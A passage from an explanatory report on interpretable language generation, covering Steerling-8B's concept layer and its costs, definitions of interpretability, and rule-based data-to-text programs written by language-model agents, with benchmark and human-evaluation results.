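| An unnamed concept | (0.5, 1) | 2 | 2.5 |
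| Remainder | (0.5, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | (2, 1) | 5 | 4 |

The total is one point higher for "1810" than for "Poland". The named concept adds one point to that difference and the remainder adds half a point, while the unnamed concept subtracts half a point. A real token has a longer list of concepts, but after the main training Madsen and colleagues limited the list to 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts.

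### How much the names explain

The parts always add up exactly because the remainder is defined as whatever is left. Splitting an ordinary network's final vector with a sparse autoencoder and adding a remainder would give an equally exact sum. Steerling differs in its training, which rewards the network for matching the concept labels and randomly drops the remainder so that the network learns to rely on the concepts.

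Madsen and colleagues report that the concept layer accounted for 87.6% of the logits on average, and 89.3% after they trained the model to follow instructions. They ignore the sign of each contribution and count the unnamed concepts together with the named ones. By this measure, the layer would account for 80% of the logit for "1810" in the example, although "dates of birth" supplies only 40%. Someone would have to study examples to interpret the unnamed concept, as with the features from a sparse autoencoder.

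Even the named concepts may not explain why the model chose one word over another. Most describe topics, and their labels apply to whole passages, typically of about 150 tokens. A concept such as "dates of birth" probably raises the scores of "1810" and "1811" by similar amounts. Any difference between the two scores would then have to come mostly from the unnamed concepts or the remainder.

The sum also does not show how the model arrived at the strength of each concept. A 32-layer transformer computes the vector that goes into the concept layer, and this transformer is no easier to read than the networks in earlier sections. Madsen and colleagues accept this and say they do not claim to make the whole model understandable.

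To trace the link to the prompt, they use integrated gradients with the vector for a blank as the neutral baseline. Blanks appeared throughout the model's training, but vectors partway between a blank and "1810" never did.

Readable concepts should also let people control the text. The editors of a restaurant guide, for instance, might suppress a concept for prices so that the model stops describing Cotto's "low price range". But simply subtracting the concept's vector can raise the scores of unrelated words. This happened to "problem" and "breakpoints" when the researchers subtracted a concept for academic publishing, so they changed the method to only lower scores.

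Adding a concept did not work reliably at first either. After the main training, some less common concepts stayed inactive however strongly the researchers pushed them. The researchers then trained the model specifically to respond to such changes. Average scores from a language model judge rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2 for the target concept's presence, and from 0.97 to 1.06 for the quality of the text. Naming the concept in the prompt, which they tested only on the earlier version, had scored 0.91 for presence and 1.59 for quality. Controlling the concept directly therefore made it more present in the text than prompting did, but prompting produced much better writing.

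### Whether the cost grows with size

Madsen and colleagues argue that the concept layer has a small, fixed cost that does not grow as models get larger. To test this, they trained smaller models with and without the layer, using both ordinary next-token prediction and Steerling's method of filling in blanks. For each type, they estimated the lowest loss $\mathcal{L}^*$ that a given amount of computation $C$ could achieve, and fitted the curve

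$$\mathcal{L}^*(C)=aC^{\alpha}$$

A more negative $\alpha$ means that the loss falls faster:

| Type of model | $\alpha$ | Fall in loss with ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token, no concept layer | −0.060 | 13% |
| Next-token, with concept layer | −0.070 | 15% |
| Blank-filling, no concept layer | −0.053 | 11% |
| Blank-filling, with concept layer | −0.072 | 15% |

Taken literally, these curves imply that models with concept layers would eventually overtake the others, though Madsen and colleagues don't claim this. Their list of concepts was the same length for every model, so the concept layer made up about 89% of the weights in the smallest models and only 4% in Steerling. This probably put the smallest models at a disadvantage that shrank as models grew, which would make the curves steeper.

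The results are fairly good evidence that the design's penalty does not grow rapidly within the range tested, but that range is narrow. The paper describes it as three orders of magnitude, yet the largest computing budget for the models with concept layers was about 31 times the smallest. Steerling used about 250 times that largest budget.

Estimates for much larger sizes are very uncertain. The researchers also fitted a curve with a floor, a loss that no amount of training could get below. They estimated this floor at 1.94 (90% interval 0.14 to 2.47) for blank-filling models with concept layers and 2.66 (interval 1.95 to 2.84) for those without. The intervals overlap, so the data do not establish which type would eventually reach the lower loss.

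The same curve predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and the actual loss was 2.72. That is reasonably close for such a large extrapolation, but it only shows that models with concept layers improve fairly predictably. Measuring how much the layer reduces performance at this size would require an otherwise identical model without it, but Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling with other developers' models instead.

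On seven benchmarks, Steerling averaged 51.6%, about a tenth below the 57.8% average of six open models of similar size. After instruction training, it averaged 33.6% on a partly different set of tests, about a quarter below the 45.4% average of five other models. None of the comparison models is newer than early 2025, so they are also far behind today's best models.

The concept layer may not have caused the gap. The rival models used between 2 and 16 times as much computation in training, and Steerling's main training included little mathematics or code. The researchers also hid too many words late in that training, which lowered some of its scores. So the benchmarks do not show that interpretability made Steerling worse, or that it had almost no effect on its performance. Guide Labs has a product built on the model, so independent tests would be especially useful.

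The clearest evidence that designing for interpretability can make a model worse comes from one of the company's smaller experiments. Madsen and colleagues trained a model with about 1.5 billion weights and without a remainder, so its predictions had to depend entirely on the concepts. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, its accuracy levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the same model with a remainder. Random guessing would get 25%. The loss was also higher throughout training, so they kept the remainder in Steerling.

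### What counts as interpretable

The disagreement about cost is partly about what "interpretable" means. Leo Gao and colleagues use it to mean that a task depends on a small circuit, and they count the connections. Madsen and colleagues measure, among other things, how much of a logit passes through the concept layer and whether the concepts match their names. A design could do well on one group's measures and badly on the other's.

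Yutong Gao and colleagues use a broader test in their survey. They call a design interpretable if its readable parts help to produce the output, so that changing those parts changes the result. The parts do not have to explain everything. Despite its optimism about the trade-off, the survey names a drawback for each of its five types of design:

- **Readable calculations**, such as adding up a separate curve for each input. They can limit what the network is able to learn and make training less efficient.
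- **Named concepts**, as in Steerling. They can limit the network or require extra labels.
- **Separated representations.** In Backpack models, for instance, each word has several fixed vectors for its different meanings, and the model predicts from a weighted sum of them. Such separation is hard to enforce without many labels or a loss of flexibility.
- **Separate modules**, with a router that sends each input to some of them. The routing makes training more complicated.
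- **Sparse networks**, such as the ones that predict Python code. They can be harder to train and less capable.

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, make the strongest claim, that the trade-off is an artefact of how people design models. They define interpretability for a person with a fixed vocabulary and limited time, and set three requirements. First, the model must use each concept as that person does, so a change that makes an apple larger in the person's judgment must also raise the model's score for size. Second, the concepts alone must determine the output. Third, the model must combine the concepts simply enough for the person to follow, so a rule with a thousand conditions fails even if every condition is clear.

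The systems in this report meet these conditions to very different degrees:

| System | Concepts mean what a person expects | Nothing else affects the output | A person can work through it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program for "1810" | Yes, because programmers chose the names | Yes | Yes |
| Quotation circuit in a sparse network | Mostly, but researchers inferred the meanings afterwards | Nearly, on this one task | Yes, with nine connections |
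| Steerling-8B | Often; a language model rated the match 3.8 out of 5 | No, because of the unnamed concepts and the remainder | Only the final sum, with up to 160 concepts and a remainder |

Barbiero and colleagues report that language models built according to their theory matched equivalent opaque models without any loss of interpretability. If so, the trade-off does not hold for every language model. Comparing equivalent models is also a fairer test than comparing Steerling with rivals that had more training. But a match between one pair of models does not establish that larger ones would match too, and the computation required can rise quickly, as it did for the sparse networks. The theory also allows a residual part beside the interpretable one, so the result depends on keeping that part from undermining the explanation.

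## Rule-based generators written by language models

The designs in the last section keep a neural network in the generator and make part of it readable. Since about 2024, some researchers have instead used a language model to write the rules for a rule-based generator, which then runs without the model. The work of writing and maintaining rules by hand was one of the main reasons for giving up the older systems, and making that work much easier would remove that reason.

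### A rule for each combination of facts

Warczyński and colleagues presented the first of these systems in September 2024. They trained it on WebNLG, the collection of facts and human-written texts behind the contests described earlier. For each training example, they asked a language model for a short piece of Python code that would turn the facts into the human-written text. They then ran the code to test it, and had the model repair code that failed. Training in this case means collecting rules, and no network's weights change. A rule for Chopin might look like this:

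```
if fact_types == {"birth year", "birthplace"}:
    year = value("birth year")
    place = value("birthplace")
    text = f"{subject} was born in {year} in {place}."
    return text
```

Each rule covers one combination of fact types. When the input has a combination without a rule, a fixed part of the program splits the facts into combinations that have rules, applies a rule to each, and joins the results.

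Training produced 3,408 rules, and the full system has about 110,000 more. The number of rules grows quickly when each rule covers one exact combination of fact types. WebNLG inputs contain one to seven facts, and a subject area with 20 types of fact has about 138,000 possible combinations of up to seven types.

The system got better BLEU scores than the same language model writing the texts directly, and it hallucinated less than BART fine-tuned on the same examples. But it needs human-written texts to learn from and cannot handle subjects absent from them. In a later comparison by Lango and Dušek, it scored 0.328 BLEU on the whole WebNLG test set.

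The evidence that people can repair it quickly is thin, since the three-minute average mentioned earlier comes from one programmer and five faulty outputs.

### Five agents that write a program

Lango and Dušek, two of the first system's three creators, published a second system in 2025. It needs only the facts, not human-written texts. Five "agents" build the program. Four are language models with different instructions, and the fifth, the Evaluator, combines a language model with software that runs Python code.

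1. The Test Engineer lists every type of fact in the data and writes sample inputs, 50 at a time, until at least three tests cover each type.
2. The Software Architect designs the program as a list of functions, with a description of what each should do.
3. The Software Engineer writes the functions one by one.
4. The Evaluator runs the program on the tests and asks Llama 3.3 whether each output correctly states the facts. It stops after five failures.
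5. The Code Analyst compares the design, the code and the failures, and decides whether to rewrite certain functions or go back to the Architect for a new design.

The loop ends when the program passes every test or after 25 rounds (10 for GPT-4.1, the most expensive model to run). Lango and Dušek ran the whole process three times with each model and kept the program that passed the most tests.

The programs average 168 lines. A typical one groups the facts by subject, attaches some of them to the subject as modifiers, builds a clause and turns it into a sentence, much like the later stages of the classical pipeline. WebNLG was too large to handle at once, so the agents wrote a separate program for each of its 16 topics.

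The table compares three sets of these programs with BART and with Llama 3.3, which was given the facts and asked to describe them. Llama 3.3 also judged the outputs in the last three columns.

| Generator | BLEU, all topics | BLEU, unfamiliar topics | Outputs with unsupported statements | Outputs with omissions | Grammatical outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BART | 0.435 | 0.305 | 51.0% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
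| Prompted Llama 3.3 | 0.362 | 0.333 | 4.4% | 8.0% | 75.2% |
| Programs by GPT-4.1 | 0.393 | 0.362 | 2.9% | 11.1% | 73.4% |
| Programs by Qwen 3 235B | 0.394 | 0.377 | 2.6% | 4.0% | 72.9% |
| Programs by Llama 3.3 | 0.286 | 0.286 | 4.9% | 12.6% | 63.5% |

The best programs beat BART on unfamiliar topics and beat prompted Llama on BLEU throughout. But part of their advantage over Llama comes from the stronger model that wrote them. When Llama wrote the programs itself, they scored worse on every measure in the table than the texts Llama wrote directly.

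One of those results reverses on the counterfactual data, where the facts were altered. Prompted Llama added unsupported statements to 20.9% of its outputs, compared with 7.0% for the programs it wrote. Since the same model was involved both times, this is fairly good evidence that removing the model from the finished generator helps keep learned facts out of the text.

The judge may have favoured the programs, though. During training, the agents revised each program until Llama 3.3 approved its outputs or time ran out, and Llama 3.3 then scored the final results.

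In a human evaluation, six specialists checked 100 outputs from each of BART, Llama and the programs written by GPT-4.1. They found major hallucinations in 40% of BART's texts, 5% of Llama's and none of the programs'. They found minor ones, such as misspelt names, in 22% of BART's texts, 7% of Llama's and none of the programs'. Llama and the programs each left something out of 6% of texts. The programs were no less fluent than the neural systems: 19% of their texts had grammatical errors or were hard to read, compared with 22% of Llama's and 20% of BART's. Because the specialists checked only 100 of the programs' texts, the programs' true hallucination rate could still be as high as about 3%.

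The programs were also faster, generating text for the whole WebNLG test set in 7 seconds on an ordinary processor, while BART took 249 seconds and Llama 6,360 seconds on a graphics processor.

### Where the programs fall short

A program can express only the types of fact it was written to handle, and the data must define them in the way the program requires. Some programs crashed on the GEM contest's data because its dates were in a different format. A developer could fix that quickly, but a language model generating the text directly would probably not have needed the fix.

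Altered facts also made the programs' writing worse. Of the GPT-4.1 programs' outputs, 73.0% were grammatical on the true facts and 51.7% on the counterfactual ones. The other systems' scores fell too (Llama's from 98.4% to 81.8%, and BART's from 68.9% to 42.6%), so some of this drop may come from the judge marking strange statements as ungrammatical.

On the dialogue data, the GPT-4.1 program's BLEU score was 0.31, far below BART's 0.94, because the program was written without the human phrasing that BART had learned. The judge rated the program higher on every other measure. It found omissions in 2.2% of the program's outputs and 13.9% of BART's. It rated 92.3% of the program's outputs grammatical, compared with about half of BART's. A company that needs a particular house style would have to write it into the rules.

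The neural systems in these tests are also old. In *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026) gave newer models three examples with each request. On the 2020 WebNLG data, the models' BLEU scores were between 52 and 55 out of 100. A fine-tuned T5-large, an older network similar to BART, scored about the same, at 54. This study calculated BLEU differently, so its scores are not comparable with those in the table. People also checked 110 texts by one newer model, Nemotron-3-Ultra, and found one with an omission and nine with unsupported elaborations. If the standards were similar, this model leaves out fewer facts than the GPT-4.1 programs did but still adds more unsupported content.

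The same study points to a possible weakness in the agents' loop. Two language models that judged the texts caught most of the contradictions and omissions, but flagged only one of 12 elaborations that people had found. One kind of elaboration rewords a fact to mean more than the data do, as when "club" becomes "plays for". If the Evaluator also misses such elaborations, it could approve a rule that contains one, and the program would then repeat the mistake for every player with a club in the data. But a developer who noticed the mistake once could correct all those texts by changing one line.

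### Finding the line behind a word

In the test described earlier, Lango and Dušek asked two engineers to find the line of code behind a highlighted word. GPT-4.1 agents had written the code. One engineer had two years of experience and the other more than ten. After getting to know the code, they worked through 25 texts, each shown with the facts it was based on.

Both engineers found the right line every time, in an average of 9.6 seconds. A circuit graph for one word of text from a neural generator takes hours of work and provides only a partial explanation.

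In the second task, the engineers had to repair the outputs in which the human evaluators had found omissions. They could run the code but not use AI assistants. They fixed all the outputs, nearly always in under five minutes each. They said the code was fully understandable, though it contained unused parts and could have been tidier.

These are good results, but the tests were small and fairly easy. A perfect score on 25 examples is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 11%. Finding the line that prints "1810" takes less understanding than explaining why the program chose one sentence structure over another. In the repair task, an evaluator checked the corrected texts for omissions, but this check would not reveal whether a repair had damaged other texts. Reiter's warning about rules that break one another applies to these programs too, because many different sentences pass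 through the same functions.

### Whether 110,000 rules are a white box

Warczyński and colleagues describe their system as fully interpretable. Lango and Dušek accept that it is technically interpretable, but argue that the number of templates limits its interpretability and makes it hard to maintain.

If all of the first system's rules are about five lines long, it has roughly 570,000 lines of code, while the 16 programs of the second have about 2,700. At ten seconds per line, someone could read the second system in a working day, but the first would take about 39 weeks of full-time work. A person should be able to work through a simulatable model in "reasonable time". Lipton concedes that views of what is reasonable could differ by several orders of magnitude, but few people would call 39 weeks reasonable.

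A single sentence may still be easier to trace in the larger system, because a developer only has to see how the program split the facts and read the few rules it applied. Each rule stands alone, so editing one does not change the others. But the same fault can occur in many rules. To replace the phrase "was born in", a developer has to change the rule for year and place, the rule for year, place and instrument, and every other rule that contains the phrase. In a 168-line program, one change might be enough, but it could also affect sentences that the developer did not have in mind.

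Software can answer some questions about a rule set that is too large to read, such as which rules mention a price. Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026) planted structural faults in rule sets and report in *Hybrid AI Patterns* that automatic checks found all of them, whatever the size of the set. Language models did much worse as reviewers. When a set of 64 rules contained one that could never apply, they noticed it in only two or three cases out of ten.

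The first system therefore lets someone inspect how it produced a particular sentence, but it is too large to understand as a whole, so it is hard to predict how it will treat unfamiliar data.

A model-written rule set can be smaller than this. In *RuleChef*, Kovács, Verdha and Recski (2026) had a language model write rules for finding names, dates and other personal details in court decisions. Their program tests each rule on separate examples and drops any that don't help. In one experiment, more rounds of revision reduced the set from 21 rules to nine. The accuracy score for names, places and similar details rose from 35.9 to 47.8 out of 100, while the score for details with a regular format, such as dates, hardly changed. However, the task was to label text rather than generate it. In the main experiment, 22 rules found 72% of the personal details, while a neural network trained for the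 task found 92%.

### Rules that a person approves

Both Charles University systems use automatic tests to decide whether to accept a rule. In *Collaborative Neural-Symbolic Rule Generation for Explainable Data-to-Text Systems*, Simonazzi and Dal Palù use language models to suggest rules, and a person decides which to accept. The rules are added to their existing generator, which is written in Prolog, a programming language based on logical rules. The generator represents a message as a tree of concepts, rewrites the tree in stages until it becomes a sentence, and records every rule it applies.

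One model, the Writer, produces examples of a kind of phrase, such as "I have been studying English for five years" and "They have been living in this city since 2010". The Planner identifies the pattern, which is "for" with a length of time and "since" with a starting date. The Developer translates the pattern into Prolog. The user can inspect, correct or reject the result at each step, and only approved rules enter the generator. The models cost about two euro cents for a complete run.

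The models can also generate different ways to express the same idea. For "the first series is greater than the second series", they produced rules that would allow "surpasses" or reverse the comparison to say that the second is less than the first.

Simonazzi and Dal Palù report that the models sometimes proposed inconsistent or overly general rules, which the human check removed. Their paper has no numerical measure of text quality or labour saved, so it is evidence that the method can work, but not of how well it works.

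Its examples also show the kinds of errors a reviewer has to catch. The simplified rule for "since" requires a date, so it would not cover "since childhood". Another simplified rule puts Italian adjectives after the noun. That is the usual order, but if the rule applied to words like "first", it would be wrong for "la prima serie" (the first series), a phrase from the same paper. An Italian speaker could easily spot this in one rule, but might miss it after approving a hundred others.

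Handschuh and colleagues argue that when a model drafts the rules, the bottleneck is checking them, since writing them takes little effort. In five trials, a model had to turn "a claim above 500 francs needs a receipt" into a formal rule. All five drafts passed six hidden tests, though two drafts needed a repair first. But a draft that passes every test can still be wrong in a case the tests don't cover. For example, tests with claims of 300 and 700 francs would not reveal that a rule wrongly demanded a receipt for a claim of exactly 500 francs.

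Kovács and colleagues noticed that a model-written rule for quantities was matching case numbers such as 1432/03. They gave the model one sentence of feedback on that rule and comments on two others, and it revised the set in 92 seconds. The accuracy score for quantities rose from 5.7 to 35.6 out of 100. The score for demographic details, which nobody had commented on, fell from 40.4 to 37.7. That drop is within the variation they saw between some repeated runs, so the feedback may not have caused it, but it is a reason to test the whole rule set after each change.

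Handschuh and colleagues also describe a design that keeps the language model in the finished generator but limits its role. The model writes the words around a gap without seeing the value that belongs there, and a rule fills the gap from the database. Another rule rejects the model's words if they contain a digit. In a sentence about Chopin, "1810" could then come only from the database, although nobody could fully explain why the model wrote "was born in" rather than "came into the world in".

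### Reasons that the code leaves out

A program written by a language model can be as readable as one written by a person, but the model's reasons for writing it that way are no easier to recover than its reasons for any other text. Simonazzi and Dal Palù acknowledge this when they call language models "opaque sources of candidate knowledge".

The reasons behind the rule hardly matter for "1810", because the year comes from the stored fact whoever wrote the rule. They matter more when a developer wants to change the design. In one experiment, Lango and Dušek replaced the Architect's design with a fixed one by a person, and the resulting programs scored lower on all four automatic measures of quality. The model's design choices evidently helped, but the code does not record why the model made them. A developer also cannot easily tell whether an unused function is left over from an earlier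 round or was meant for a case that the tests never reached.

The agents do leave some written reasons. The Code Analyst must justify each diagnosis with evidence from the code and the tests, and Simonazzi and Dal Palù's Developer must add a comment describing every case. These notes may help a person maintain the program, but like any model-written explanations, they may be unfaithful. People could at least question the doctors who had written MYCIN's rules.

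A language model's biases can also end up in the rules it writes. Kovács and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own work that needs systematic study. For instance, a biography program might mention a woman's marriage before her profession and do the opposite for a man. If the code tests for the person's sex, a reader can find that line and remove it. If the order instead follows from the model's general ranking of fact types, the ranking will look neutral, and someone would have to compare many biographies to notice its effect.
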